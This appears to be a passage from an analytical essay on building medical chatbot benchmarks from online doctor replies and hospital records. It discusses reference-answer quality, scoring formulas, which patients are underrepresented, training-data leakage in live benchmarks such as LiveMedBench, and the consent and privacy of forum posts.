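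Benchmark builders sometimes use votes to pick the better replies, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Ameri and colleagues found no association between voting systems and the quality of answers, but they compared sites with and without voting, so the top-voted answer on a given site may still be better than the others. Patients' reviews in China appear no more reliable. The median doctor in the study by Xie, Li and colleagues had 99.9% positive reviews, and the reviews showed almost no agreement with guideline adherence and only a weak correlation with accurate diagnosis.

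A doctor can also make the correct diagnosis without asking about serious risks. The Health Care Quality Cohort Research Group's *Anonymous Standardized Patient Visit Feedback Reports* give individual doctors feedback on their consultations. In one case, a woman who had given birth 50 days earlier wrote that she had felt low for a month and could hardly sleep. The doctor asked 5 of the 23 questions that guidelines recommend, correctly suspected depression and advised a referral to psychiatry, but never asked whether she had thought about suicide or about harming the baby. The report thanks the doctor for a "careful diagnosis". If a benchmark used this doctor's replies as the correct answer, a chatbot that asked about suicide would get no credit for asking.

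### Sixty-two words against 386

Brief replies cause a similar problem even when they are correct. The professionals' replies in ThReadMed-QA averaged 62 words and GPT-5's answers 386, so a benchmark has to compare a few points with many. Suppose a doctor tells the woman with the sore calf, "That could be a clot. Go to the ER today and don't massage it." A benchmark could score a chatbot against these three points with the formula ArchEHR-QA uses for citations, where precision is the share of the chatbot's points that the doctor also made and recall is the share of the doctor's points that the chatbot also made.

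| Chatbot's answer | Points made | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's three points only | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The doctor's three points, then three correct additions | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Nine points about pulled muscles, then the doctor's three | 12 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The second answer is probably the most useful to her. It adds that she should call an ambulance if she becomes short of breath, that people with a clot can often walk, and that the hospital may be able to help with the bill. These additions correct her false premise and address her worry about money, but they lower the chatbot's score by a third.

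The third answer deserves its low score. The patient is hoping to hear that she has pulled a muscle, and after nine points about stretching and ice packs, she may never reach the one about the clot. But the formula penalizes this answer for its length and ignores the order of its points. If the second answer moved the advice about the ER to the end, it would still score 0.67.

ThReadMed-QA's own scoring rule is more lenient toward correct additions, so the second answer could score 1. The third could too, unless the judge found that its long discussion of pulled muscles conveyed too little urgency. The doctor's reply doesn't mention the additions, so the judge also has to determine on its own whether each one is true.

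Some reference answers are even shorter. One patient in the Chinese MedDialog data complains that misplaced oil glands on the lips have merged into a white patch, which is affecting the patient's looks and mood. The doctor replies with one sentence recommending a high-frequency electrical treatment. These glands are harmless, and a chatbot that said so and explained that treatment is optional would be giving good advice, but its answer would miss the only point in the doctor's reply.

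### More references, more raters or a rubric

One remedy is to collect several expert answers to each question. The patient with the lip glands appears in *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing scoring methods. Its questions about wounds and skin problems have at least two reference answers each. For the skin questions from a Chinese forum, Yim and colleagues added two answers by board-certified dermatologists to the existing replies. The MedDialog questions, which make up more than half of the benchmark, have only one reference answer each.

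Experts rated models' answers to these questions, and the researchers measured how closely automatic scores correlated with those ratings (1 is perfect, 0 is no relationship). On the three English sets, the best of the models used as judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 0.40 to 0.43, while ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, reached 0.06 to 0.13. Newer judges may do better, but having several references did not make automatic scoring reliable.

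Extra reference answers also make scoring harder when the experts disagree. A chatbot that gets credit for matching any one expert can be rewarded for repeating that expert's mistake, but if it has to match their average, it loses marks for a sound answer that only one of them thought of. Specialists' time is also expensive, which is why researchers turned to existing replies.

Another option is to have several people rate each answer directly. This limits the effect of any one rater's quirks, but it can also obscure what only one rater knows. In the same 70 replies from the Hannover center, the pharmacologist found 12 with errors and the least experienced doctor found 4. Their agreement about errors, including those in the chatbot's replies, was only 0.486, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A majority vote would have discarded any error that only the pharmacologist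 noticed. The oncology study handled this better: two oncologists discussed their disagreements with a more senior colleague.

In principle, rubrics remove the need for a reference answer. But Cornelisse and colleagues' rubric, OMNI, asks raters to imagine what an expert would say before they score an answer. Only 3 of the 15 raters felt very confident about doing this, and 8 were only somewhat confident. Across the study's four tasks, pairs of raters chose exactly the same option 31–53% of the time. Agreement rose to 59–80% when the researchers combined the options into positive, negative and not applicable. OMNI is therefore better at showing that an answer has a problem than at measuring how serious the problem is.

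A rubric written for one question, as in HealthBench, leaves less to the rater's judgment. For the woman with the sore calf, it could give the second answer credit for mentioning breathlessness and require the advice about the ER to come first. Doctors still decide what goes in the rubric, so it can contain the same mistakes as a reply. But they can spend more time on it than a volunteer on a forum spends on a reply, and other doctors can dispute a particular criterion.

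The original reply can still help whoever writes the model answer, as replies on r/AskDocs helped Sambara and colleagues find patients' false premises. The forum doctor noticed that the woman with the red toe shouldn't be digging for a splinter, which is useful even if the reply was too short to serve as a model answer. This seems a better use of platform replies than scoring a chatbot by how closely it agrees with them.

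### Are diagnoses in records any safer?

A diagnosis in a clinical record avoids part of this problem, because the doctor has examined the patient and a later test may have corrected a first impression. But many recorded diagnoses also rest on judgment. Even in the Boston study of AMIE, tests had confirmed fewer than half of the final diagnoses. Researchers also use standardized patients to check diagnoses made in person. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, for example, sent people with scripted symptoms of diabetes or angina to clinics in rural China.

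The patient is also asking a different question from the one a confirmed diagnosis answers. The woman with the sore calf needs to know what to do tonight, and the right advice depends on what she and the chatbot can know tonight. Suppose one in five people with her symptoms has a clot. A chatbot that sends all five to the hospital has advised each of them well, even though four will turn out not to have a clot. A benchmark that used the final diagnosis as its reference answer could count those four as false alarms and would reward a chatbot that told them to stay at home.

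## Who posts, who gets a reply and who is missing

Even if every doctor's reply were correct, a benchmark built from platform exchanges would cover only people who post a question and get an answer. A chatbot that serves those people well and others badly could still get a high overall score if the others were rare in the data. Clinical records have the same weakness, but they leave out different people.

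### What posters disclose about themselves

The subreddit r/AskDocs asks posters for their age, sex and race, but they can write these details in any format or leave them out. Gupta (2025), in *AskDoc*, downloaded 177,850 posts from January 2020 to May 2022 and extracted the three details with regular expressions (text search patterns). The program first looked for the poster's sex, in words such as "woman" or codes such as "22M". It took the age from the same code if it could, and otherwise from nearby phrases such as "22 years". Race was harder to extract because "white" and "black" can also describe symptoms, such as white discharge or black toenails, so the program searched for it only within about ten words of where the poster gave their sex.

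About 92% of the posts included age and 91% included sex, but only 19.2% included race. The table shows the ages, how often someone other than the poster commented, and how often the poster then joined the discussion.

| Age | Share of posts giving an age | Received a comment | Poster replied to comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0.75% | 55.6% | 61.3% |
| 13–19 | 20.9% | 49.8% | 52.5% |
| 20–39 | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
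| 40–59 | 6.0% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| 60 and over | 2.2% | 59.9% | 64.8% |

Of the posts that gave a sex, 56% came from men and 43% from women. Of the posts that gave a race, 81% came from white people, 8.6% from Asian people, 5.7% from Hispanic or Latino people and 4.3% from Black people.

These figures count posts, and one person can write several. The age given in a post may also not be the writer's own. Parents presumably wrote most of the posts about young children, and sons and daughters may have written some of those about people over 60. The share of posts that older people wrote about themselves could therefore be below 2.2%.

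Gupta tested the program on 100 random posts and reports an accuracy of 97.6% for sex, 99% for race and 99.7% for age. (The share of 100 posts read correctly can't be 97.6%, so the score must count something else.) The program missed ages written as "mid-20s" or "twenty-five". The test shows that the program usually read the posts correctly, but not that the posters told the truth. If a 16-year-old writes "19F" and the program records a 19-year-old woman, the test counts that as correct. Anonymity may make people more honest about embarrassing symptoms, but it also prevents anyone from checking their age.

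Gupta concludes that adult white males dominate the forum. The evidence on age is strong, but the evidence on race comes from a fifth of the posts. Only 27,773 posts (15.6%) identify the poster as white, and another 143,596 don't mention race. Depending on who wrote those, the true share of white posters could in principle be anywhere from 15.6% to 96.4%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 81% white share among posts that mention race applies to the whole forum only if people who mention their race resemble those who don't. A Black patient might mention race because it affects the risk of a disease, or leave it out for fear of a worse answer.

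Even if all three percentages are right, they don't make young white men a majority. If age, sex and race were unrelated, the share of posts from white men aged 20 to 39 would be

0.702 × 0.562 × 0.811 = 0.32.

### The same forum a few years earlier

In *Examining Peer-to-Peer and Patient-Provider Interactions on a Social Media Community*, Nobles, Leas and colleagues (2020) had already studied the forum's first five years in much the same way, but without extracting ages.

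| | July 2013 to December 2018 (Nobles and colleagues) | January 2020 to May 2022 (Gupta) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 190,974 | 177,850 |
| Gave a sex | 63.8% | 91.3% |
| Women, among posts giving a sex | 32.3% | 42.7% |
| Gave a race | about 31% | 19.2% |
| White, among posts giving a race | 81% | 81% |
| Received any reply | 71.6% | 50.1% |
| Received a physician's reply | 11.2% | 35.3% |

Both studies arrived at 81%, but each calculated it from the minority of posters who mentioned their race, so the match could reflect a shared error. Some of the differences between the studies may come from their methods. Nobles and colleagues classed a post as "unknown" if it contained conflicting details, and Gupta may have counted other verified professionals, such as clinical psychologists, as physicians.

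Who posts also affects which questions get asked. Nobles and colleagues sorted the posts by topic and found that women had about three times the odds men had of asking about chronic conditions, and nearly twice the odds of asking how urgently they needed care. Women were also far more likely to ask about pregnancy, miscarriage and birth control. In the forum's early years, men wrote about two-thirds of the posts that gave the writer's sex, so a benchmark drawn from those years probably has too few questions on these subjects for a chatbot used by as many women as men.

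### Which questions get an answer

Doctors choose which posts to answer. In Gupta's data, 48.6% of posts had no comments, and about 65% had none from a physician. Most benchmarks can't use posts without a physician's reply because those posts have no reference answer. MedRedQA kept about 51,000 of 600,000 posts, or 8.5%. ThReadMed-QA, which also required answered follow-ups, kept about one in 740. A public chatbot has to respond even to the confusing or dull questions that doctors on the forum can skip.

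This second selection doesn't seem to exclude many people because of their sex or race. Nobles and colleagues found no practically important difference in the chance of a reply. For example, physicians answered 10.9% of posts by white people and 12.4% of posts by Black people. Gupta's comment rates for men and women also differ by less than four percentage points.

Age made more of a difference, and it favored older people. Posts about people aged 60 and over were more likely to receive a comment, and the posters were more likely to join the discussion. Gupta's counts show how this changes their share of the posts:

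- all posts that gave an age: 3,628 of 163,693, or 2.2%
- posts with a comment from someone else: 2,173 of 81,583, or 2.7%
- posts where the poster also replied: 1,407 of 46,906, or 3.0%

Keeping only answered threads with follow-ups may therefore slightly reduce the shortage of older people. However, these counts include comments from anyone, and a single reply from the poster is enough to be counted in the last figure.

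The selection may have a larger effect on the kinds of questions that remain. Skin problems were the most common topic in the study by Nobles and colleagues, and posters often attached a photo. Text-only benchmarks such as MedRedFlag drop many of these posts. A chatbot could do well on the remaining posts without having to ask for a better description of a rash.

The way people write may also affect whether they get an answer. *Quality Measurement of Consumer Health Questions* (Alasmari and Zhou, 2024) analyzed 624 questions about kidney disease from Yahoo! Answers and WebMD. Questions classed as high quality were more likely than low-quality ones to include personal and medical details. The paper did not test whether those questions got more replies, but it cites an earlier study which found that questions with background information were more likely to be answered.

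Their definition of quality is also narrow, combining a readability formula with the share of question words, such as "what" and "how". The woman with the sore calf uses none of their example words, so her post would probably score zero for clarity, although a doctor could see what she wants to know.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Influencing the Answerability and Popularity of a Health-Related Post*, counted replies to 18,099 health posts on MetaFilter, a general discussion site. Posts that were longer, more readable or more negative in tone drew more comments. But the average post had about 15 comments, so the study is better evidence of what makes a discussion long than of why some patients get no answer. The commenters also weren't necessarily doctors.

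In Gupta's results, posts that didn't give a sex averaged 4.07 comments, compared with 2.47 for women's posts and 2.07 for men's, so more detail may not always bring more replies. Perhaps other users were asking for the missing details, or perhaps these were general questions that anyone could answer.

*Patient Questions and Physician Responses in a Chinese Health Q&A Website* points out that patients on health Q&A sites may pay a fee to attract specialists and get preferential treatment. A dataset of specialists' replies from such a site may contain too few questions from people who couldn't afford the fee.

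None of these studies shows whether answered questions are easier for a chatbot than unanswered ones. A benchmark of answered posts is easier than real use if doctors skip posts that are too vague, but it may be harder if they skip routine questions and answer the interesting ones.

### About five older patients

The underrepresentation of older people matters because they tend to have more illnesses and take more drugs, so the same advice can be riskier for them. If 2.2% of the threads in ThReadMed-QA concerned people aged 60 and over, the 238-thread test set would contain about five such threads and the full set of 2,437 about 54.

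Suppose a chatbot gave safe advice in 80% of those 54 threads. The usual margin of error for a proportion p measured on n cases is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With p = 0.8 and n = 54, the margin is about 11 percentage points. The chatbot's true rate for older people could plausibly be from 69% to 91%, so it might fail them between one time in eleven and nearly one time in three. With five threads, the formula is unreliable, and one different answer would change the rate by 20 points.

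With the 3.0% figure from Gupta's data, there would be 73 threads and a margin of 9 points, which isn't much better. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 683 threads from older patients. If 2.2% of threads came from older patients, a dataset would need around 31,000 threads to contain that many, over three times the 9,741 that Munnangi and Savage had before they removed those with unanswered questions.

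The overall score won't reveal the problem either. If a chatbot were safe for 90% of people under 60 and 50% of people over 60, its overall score would be

0.978 × 90% + 0.022 × 50% = 89.1%.

Researchers can correct for the mix of ages by reweighting, which means counting some cases more heavily so that each group has the same influence as it would among real users:

weight = group's share of users ÷ group's share of the benchmark.

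If a quarter of a chatbot's users were 60 or over, each older patient's thread would get a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.022, or about 11.4, and each of the others a weight of 0.75 ÷ 0.978, or about 0.77. The score in the example would fall to

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 90% = 80%.

That is a fairer estimate for this chatbot's users, but it contains no new information about older people. About five of the 238 threads in the test set would now determine a quarter of the score. Each would count for five percentage points, compared with about a third of a point for each of the others.

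Reweighting also assumes that the older people in the data resemble those who are missing. Older people who post on Reddit are probably more comfortable with computers than many others their age, so giving their posts more weight can't show how a chatbot would respond to someone who struggles to type. Reweighting also can't represent a group that is absent from the data. Gupta found only 13 posts from people who identified themselves as Hawaiian, and only three of those had a comment from anyone else.

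False or missing personal details can also make the weights wrong. If a teenager claims to be 65, reweighting multiplies the teenager's influence by eleven. Four-fifths of the posts don't give the person's race, so a researcher would have to guess their weights. The researcher also has to know who uses the chatbot, and a general chatbot may have different users from one that a hospital offers its patients.

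A quick alternative is to change the age in existing posts, for example by making the 52-year-old with the sore calf 82, and see whether the chatbot's advice changes appropriately. However, this would miss other ways the posts might differ, since an actual 82-year-old might also mention a recent fall or a blood thinner, or have her daughter write the message.

### Who reaches a Boston hospital

Hospital records include many more older people. *Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission* reports a median age of 66 for 56,478 intensive care cases from MIMIC-IV, with the middle half between 54 and 78. Women made up 44.8%. A benchmark drawn from these cases would include enough people over 60 to report a separate score for them.

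Only 65,366 of the 364,627 patients in *MIMIC-IV*, whose latest versions include data up to 2022, had been in intensive care (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024). Another 141,175 (39%) had visited the emergency department without ever being admitted to hospital, which makes them more like the people who might ask a chatbot whether to seek care. Benchmarks built on discharge summaries leave these patients out, much as platform benchmarks leave out people whose posts got no answer.

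Staff also record some details that posters rarely give. Recent versions of MIMIC-IV list the patient's main language and type of insurance. The insurance categories include "Self-pay" and "No charge", so the records include some people without insurance. *Peeking into a black box*, a study of whether a model built on the older MIMIC-III is fair and works in other hospitals, uses insurance as a stand-in for income. Insurance is a rough measure of income because Medicare, a public program, covers nearly everyone over 65, rich or poor, and people that age make up a large share of intensive care patients.

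People who avoid or delay seeing a doctor are harder to account for. Nobles and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which a third of Americans, and 43% of those in low-income families, said cost had impeded their access to care. Some people who hold back from seeking care do post online. One person on r/AskDocs had been told at an urgent care center that they might have angioedema, a rapid swelling that can come from an allergic reaction, and asked whether to wait it out because of the cost of the emergency department. Another was taking a friend's sedatives to sleep and feared being labeled a drug addict if they told a doctor. A hospital would have no record of the first person's dilemma if they stayed at home, and the second might never have told a doctor about the pills.

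Even among patients who reach the hospital, some groups may have less complete records than others. If doctors order fewer tests for one group, a benchmark has less evidence for checking advice for that group. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* examined whether testing differed by race among emergency patients at the Boston hospital and at another teaching hospital in Michigan. It compared only Black and white patients, the two largest racial groups at each hospital. Even a large collection may have too few cases for some comparisons.

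| Group | r/AskDocs | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 60 and over | About 2% of posts that give an age | Common, especially in intensive care |
| Children and teenagers | Many teenagers, few young children | Leaves out people under 18 at their first visit |
| People who avoid care because of cost or shame | Some, if they post | Missing unless they eventually come in |
| People who can't write in English | Mostly missing | Present, but in the staff's words |
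| People without internet access | Missing unless someone posts for them | Present if they reach the hospital |
| People outside the United States | Present, since about half of Reddit's users live elsewhere | Almost entirely missing |

Combining the two sources would fill only some of these gaps. Neither is likely to include people who speak little English and stay at home because they are worried about the bill. People who live hours from a hospital may also be rare in MIMIC-IV, although they need different advice about when to leave for one.

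### What better collection would record

A platform could collect personal details in a short form instead of relying on what people mention in their posts. The form should have separate questions about the patient and the writer, so that a daughter's question about her father isn't counted as a young woman's. Besides age, sex and race, it could cover country, the patient's first language, whether they have already seen a doctor and whether cost is keeping them from seeing one. It should record "prefer not to say" separately from a blank, because the two may have different causes. The answers might still be untrue, but there would be much less need to guess patients' details.

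Benchmark builders could report how many people from each group remained after every filter. Readers could then see, for example, whether removing posts with photos sharply reduced the number of older patients. Builders could also set a minimum for each important group, such as the 683 threads needed for a margin of 3 points, and keep recruiting until they reached it.

Researchers could test whether unanswered questions are different by paying physicians to answer a random sample of the posts that no doctor had chosen. Comparing chatbots' scores on that sample with their scores on posts that doctors chose to answer would show how much those choices distort the results. The physicians would need the same time and instructions for both sets. Otherwise, a difference in their answers could be mistaken for a difference in the questions.

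Records would be better if they came from several hospitals, including small and rural ones, and from clinics where people go with minor complaints. Staff could note how long each patient waited before coming, why they waited and how they first described the problem. This would help researchers study the decision to seek care, at least among people who eventually went. To reach people who never went, researchers would have to recruit outside hospitals and websites, for instance by telephone or through community groups, and ask people what they would type to a chatbot.

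Each extra detail makes a person easier to identify. If a 74-year-old woman mentions her first language, a rare disease and the country where she lives, her post may match only a few people. The groups that most need better coverage are often the smallest, which makes their members easier to identify.

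## Leakage into training data, consent and access

Posts on r/AskDocs are open to everyone, including companies that train language models. A model's training data may therefore already include a benchmark's questions and the doctors' replies that serve as reference answers, which researchers call leakage.

Reddit sells some of this access. Its user agreement of July 1, 2026 gives it a permanent license to users' content, including "the right to use Your Content to train AI and machine learning models". Redact's *Reddit sells your posts to train AI* quotes the clause and says Reddit passes the license on to Google and OpenAI. Reddit's chief executive complained in a BNN Bloomberg (2024) report that other companies have simply copied the posts.

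*BRIDGE* takes some of its test items from HealthCareMagic-100k, a set of patient-doctor exchanges from an online platform. ChatDoctor's developers trained it on the same set, so its training data included the answers to those items. The same is true of any other model trained on the set.

If a model has seen a share s of the test items, its score is

score = s × (score on seen items) + (1 − s) × (score on unseen items).

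Suppose a chatbot safely answers 90% of the benchmark posts that were in its training data and 60% of the others. If 40% of the posts were in its training data, it scores 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%. A new patient's question isn't in the training data, so the 60% rate applies to it. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can't calculate the share of benchmark posts in that data and subtract the resulting inflation from the score.

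### A benchmark that collects new cases

One remedy is to use only questions written after the model's training data ended (its cutoff). *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers new cases every week from four medical sites. Patients write to doctors on iCliniq, while students and doctors discuss cases on Student Doctor Network, a North American forum. DXY and Medlive are Chinese sites mainly for health professionals, although DXY has a section where doctors answer questions. A good score may therefore partly show that a model can talk to clinicians.

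Simple rules first select text-only threads in English or Chinese, from January 2023 onward, with a medical topic and a reply from a verified doctor. Three AI programs then process each thread:

1. The first extracts the patient's facts, the main question and the doctor's advice, and drops the thread if any of these is missing.
2. The second checks that the question is a medical one, that the patient has given more than half of the facts needed to answer it, and that medical evidence supports the advice.
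3. The third checks that everything extracted appears in the original thread, then writes it up as a short case.

To check the advice, the second program searches guidelines, research papers and reference works. Each piece of advice scores 1 if the evidence supports it, 0.5 if it is standard and safe but not covered by the evidence, and 0 if the evidence contradicts it. A single 0 removes the case, and the advice as a whole must score above 0.5. This should remove much of the plainly wrong advice that makes doctors' online replies risky as reference answers. But it can't catch what a doctor left out, so the doctor who suspected depression in a new mother but never asked about suicide could still pass.

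Requiring enough facts can also exclude posts that test whether a chatbot asks for missing information. Suppose the program listed six relevant facts for the woman with the sore calf: when the pain began, whether the leg is swollen, whether she has traveled, and whether she has chest pain, trouble breathing or a previous clot. Her post gives exactly half of them, so the benchmark would drop it. Only 4.5% of the finished cases have seeking context as their main theme, and 3.3%, or about 91 cases, have emergency referral.

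Rewriting also removes much of the patient's wording. The first program is told to cut greetings, thanks and "emotional fluff", and to turn a worry into an explicit question. In Yan and colleagues' example, "I am worried about this lump" becomes a question about what might cause the lump and whether it needs urgent care. The patient never asked about urgency, so the rewritten question hints to the chatbot that it should address it.

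A small Qwen model turns the doctor's advice into a rubric of criteria weighted from −10 to 10, and GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each one. The benchmark has 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria, about six per case. Two physicians reviewed 50 of the cases; one approved 96% of the criteria and the other 91%. The rubric scores correlated with the physicians' own scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 when GPT-4.1 rated each answer as a whole.

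New cases don't help if the rubric has no criterion for the mistake a model makes. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted single errors, such as a wrong dose, into answers to questions from LiveMedBench, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. On all three, the score most often stayed the same, and sometimes it rose. Clinicians reviewed a sample from HealthBench, and in about 80% of reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. A rubric's author can foresee that a chatbot might play down an emergency, but can't foresee every wrong number it might give.

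### Why newer cases produced lower scores

GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models Yan and colleagues tested, with 39.2%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 38.5% and Grok 4.1 with 28.3%. All 38 date from January 2026 or earlier. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, have since run the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on the benchmark, but they used a cheaper grader and warn that their scores aren't comparable with the official ones.

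The benchmark's main scores cover every case since January 2023, although the paper's title calls it "contamination-free". Each model's listed cutoff or release date is later than that, so any of them could have seen some of the cases. Yan and colleagues therefore also scored each model only on cases after its cutoff. Of the 38 models, 32 (84%) scored lower on those cases than on the full set, and Kimi K2 had the largest fall, 3.99%.

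That comparison understates the difference between older and newer cases, because the full set contains both:

older score − newer score = (full score − newer score) ÷ share of older cases.

If half of the cases were older than Kimi K2's cutoff, the real difference would be twice the reported fall.

Even if the difference is real, leakage may not be the cause. The models answered many of the same newer cases, so nearly all of them would have scored lower if those cases happened to be harder, which could happen if the mix of sites or specialties changed. Newer cases may also depend on guidelines published after a model's cutoff, and Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to both leakage and outdated knowledge.

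To examine the second cause, they gave six models access to medical literature while answering cases from January 2026.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases, with literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0% | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
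| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

Every model improved with access to medical literature. Qwen3-14B recovered its whole loss, while GPT-5.2 regained only 0.3 of the 2.4 points it had lost. However, the experiment didn't test whether access to literature also helped the models on the older cases. If it helps just as much there, the recovery isn't evidence that the models' knowledge was out of date. The program that vetted the doctors' advice had also searched medical literature, so access to similar sources may simply have helped the models match the advice the program approved.

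The paper's error analysis doesn't fit well with outdated knowledge as the explanation either. GPT-4.1 sorted the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of the leading models by cause. It attributed no more than about 8% to gaps in knowledge and 35–48% to a failure to take account of the patient's details. Those cases came from the whole benchmark, though, so the causes could differ among the newer cases.

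The timing of the drops in scores would be better evidence. If leakage is responsible, each model's scores should drop at its own training cutoff. If newer cases are harder, all the models should do worse in the same months, including those trained later. Outdated knowledge could also cause a drop at the cutoff, so researchers would need a further check, such as new questions about the same conditions as the older threads. Scores should be lower on the new questions if a model memorized the threads, but about the same if it learned the medicine.

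A live benchmark also has to keep growing. Dixit and Hosseini's paper (September 2026) still uses 2,756 cases, the same number as the original. A model trained since then could have seen all of them. *LiveClin* (2026) describes a different benchmark, built from recent case reports in medical journals and updated twice a year. Clinicians write those reports, so they don't show how patients ask questions.

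### Who may use the Boston records

Hospital records are less likely to leak into training data because they aren't on the open web. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, requires researchers to complete a training course and sign an agreement not to identify anyone, not to share access and to use the data only for scientific research.

These rules don't prevent leakage, because approved researchers can train models on the notes. *Assisting Patients with Reliable Information Gathering* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of BioBERT, a small medical model, and reports that the model's training data included all the MIMIC notes. A high score for such a model on a MIMIC benchmark would be suspect. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) ask researchers to treat models derived from the data as sensitive and share them only under the same agreement.

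The agreement also limits which models researchers can test, because it prohibits sending the records to outside companies. In *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), PhysioNet suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, as long as researchers opted out of human review. Its newer notice, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), endorses no service and strongly recommends running models locally. The notice repeats the ban on sending data through APIs, which let one program query another, but also gives conditions for using them. Researchers must verify that the company won't keep the data, train on it or let staff read it, and they shouldn't use the service if they can't.

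These rules limited Hager and colleagues to Llama 2 models. Researchers can now run much better models on their own computers, but many people use chatbots that run only on a company's servers. Testing those chatbots on MIMIC depends on privacy guarantees that an outside researcher may be unable to check.

Few outsiders can quickly repeat a test on these records. In June 2026, PhysioNet warned in its *2026 News* that staffing changes were likely to cause significant delays in approving applications. Public posts are easier to get, but rebuilding a dataset from them is still not easy. Reddit offers free access for non-commercial research, subject to conditions. In *Reddit*, NetLab UFRJ compared two requests that differed only in how the results were sorted and found little overlap between the two sets of posts. A team that wants to check a benchmark's results therefore needs the original researchers'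 saved copy.

### What the posters agreed to

A saved copy of a dataset may contain posts that their writers later deleted. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* describes how even people with temporary accounts delete posts. Reddit requires companies that license its content to respect deletions. *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts*, from Pixel Envy, raises the question of whether a post can really be removed from a model that has already learned from it. Removing a post from a benchmark is much easier, but everyone with a copy has to keep checking it against the site.

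Reddit's *Privacy Policy* warns users that their public posts may appear in chatbots' answers and that other people may reshare them without permission. Accepting those terms is weak consent to having a post used as a test item. All the posts in MedRedQA are older than the current user agreement. The person who asked r/AskDocs about taking a friend's sedatives was afraid to tell even a doctor, and might well have objected to researchers studying the question for years.

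Yan and colleagues defend copying posts for LiveMedBench as fair use under US law. They took only text visible without a login, and they say they use it for academic purposes and don't train models on it. But fair use is an exception to copyright and has no bearing on whether patients consented. The patients in MIMIC didn't individually agree either, because the Boston hospital's ethics board waived consent. However, people who use the hospital's data must sign a promise not to identify anyone, which readers of public posts don't have to do.

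Removing the username gives limited protection when a post is long. The sister of the woman with the sore calf would recognize her from the flight, the garden and the $900 bill. A stranger could search for one of her sentences. In *Reddit Research Ethics*, Reagle (2023) describes trying to find the Reddit posts behind 22 research reports. He found the sources for all 3 reports that quoted posts word for word, and for 11 of the 19 that reworded them. A post may not include the person's real name, but other posts from the same account may reveal a town or a job.

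Sambara and colleagues avoided this risk in their paper on false premises by printing invented examples, such as the woman with the red toe, so searching for their wording won't lead to a real patient's post. But readers can't judge from these examples how real patients wrote. The practice also protects posters only from readers of the paper, because anyone with a copy of MedRedQA still has the original posts.

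Yin and colleagues instead relied on removing usernames and other direct identifiers. They copied 415,602 posts from the schizophrenia section of the Mental Health Forum, where patients, relatives and friends talk to each other. They didn't try to identify anyone, and they describe the data as having "minimal privacy concerns". However, they name the forum, which would help someone trace a distinctive sentence, and they don't mention asking its members for permission.

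Posts from a peer forum for people with schizophrenia were used to write 1,050 question-and-answer pairs for training and testing models. One question is "What is a schizophrenic afraid of?", and the answers come from what members wrote about their own fears. Someone who confided in other people with the same illness might object to this use even if nobody ever identified them. Because the posts come from peers, they also don't supply doctors' answers for checking a chatbot's medical advice.

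A platform could ask for permission when someone posts and keep the test questions on its own server, where developers would submit their models for scoring. This would reduce leakage and keep private stories out of circulation, but outside researchers would find it harder to spot bad questions or wrong reference answers. Some people would also refuse permission. If those with the most embarrassing problems refused most often, the benchmark would lose questions that people may be especially likely to ask a chatbot instead of a doctor.

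## Whether a recorded consultation can test a live conversation

In a recorded consultation, the patient answered only the questions the doctor asked, but a chatbot may ask different ones, a problem that consent and secrecy don't solve.

Suppose the woman with the sore calf had consulted a doctor by text. The doctor asked when the swelling began, and she replied, "This morning. It was fine last night." A chatbot given her first message might instead ask whether she is short of breath, which is arguably the better question because breathlessness could mean that a clot has reached her lungs. But a benchmark that compares the chatbot's question with the doctor's would give it no credit. If the benchmark then continued with her recorded reply, the chatbot could reasonably conclude that she became breathless this morning, tell her to call an ambulance, and lose points for reacting to a symptom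 she never reported.

Munnangi and Savage removed this mismatch in one run of ThReadMed-QA by restoring the professionals' replies, but this also removed the model's questions from the conversation. Three newer benchmarks based on Chinese online consultations try other solutions.

### Stopping at a difficult moment

*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests only one reply per consultation, so no later message has to fit the model's reply. It uses consultations from JD Health, an internet hospital that serves patients across China, and includes only those in which the patient sent a medical image, such as a photo of a rash or a lab report. One AI program picked out the doctors' replies that required medical judgment, and a second kept those for which the images mattered. The benchmark cuts each consultation just before the highest-ranked of these replies, and the model then writes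 the reply. Physicians reviewed 200 of the cut points and rejected one. The full set has 5,620 cases from 64 departments.

Claude Opus 4.7 drafted a rubric for each case from the conversation and the doctor's reply, then revised it after physicians commented on it. Gemini 3 Pro graded the answers without seeing the doctor's reply. The best of the 19 models, all from mid-2026 or earlier, scored around 50 out of 100, and the doctors' original replies scored higher than every model. Two Claude models met more of the positive criteria than the doctors did, but also made more of the errors the rubrics penalize. The comparison may favor the doctors, because each rubric was drafted partly from the doctor's own reply.

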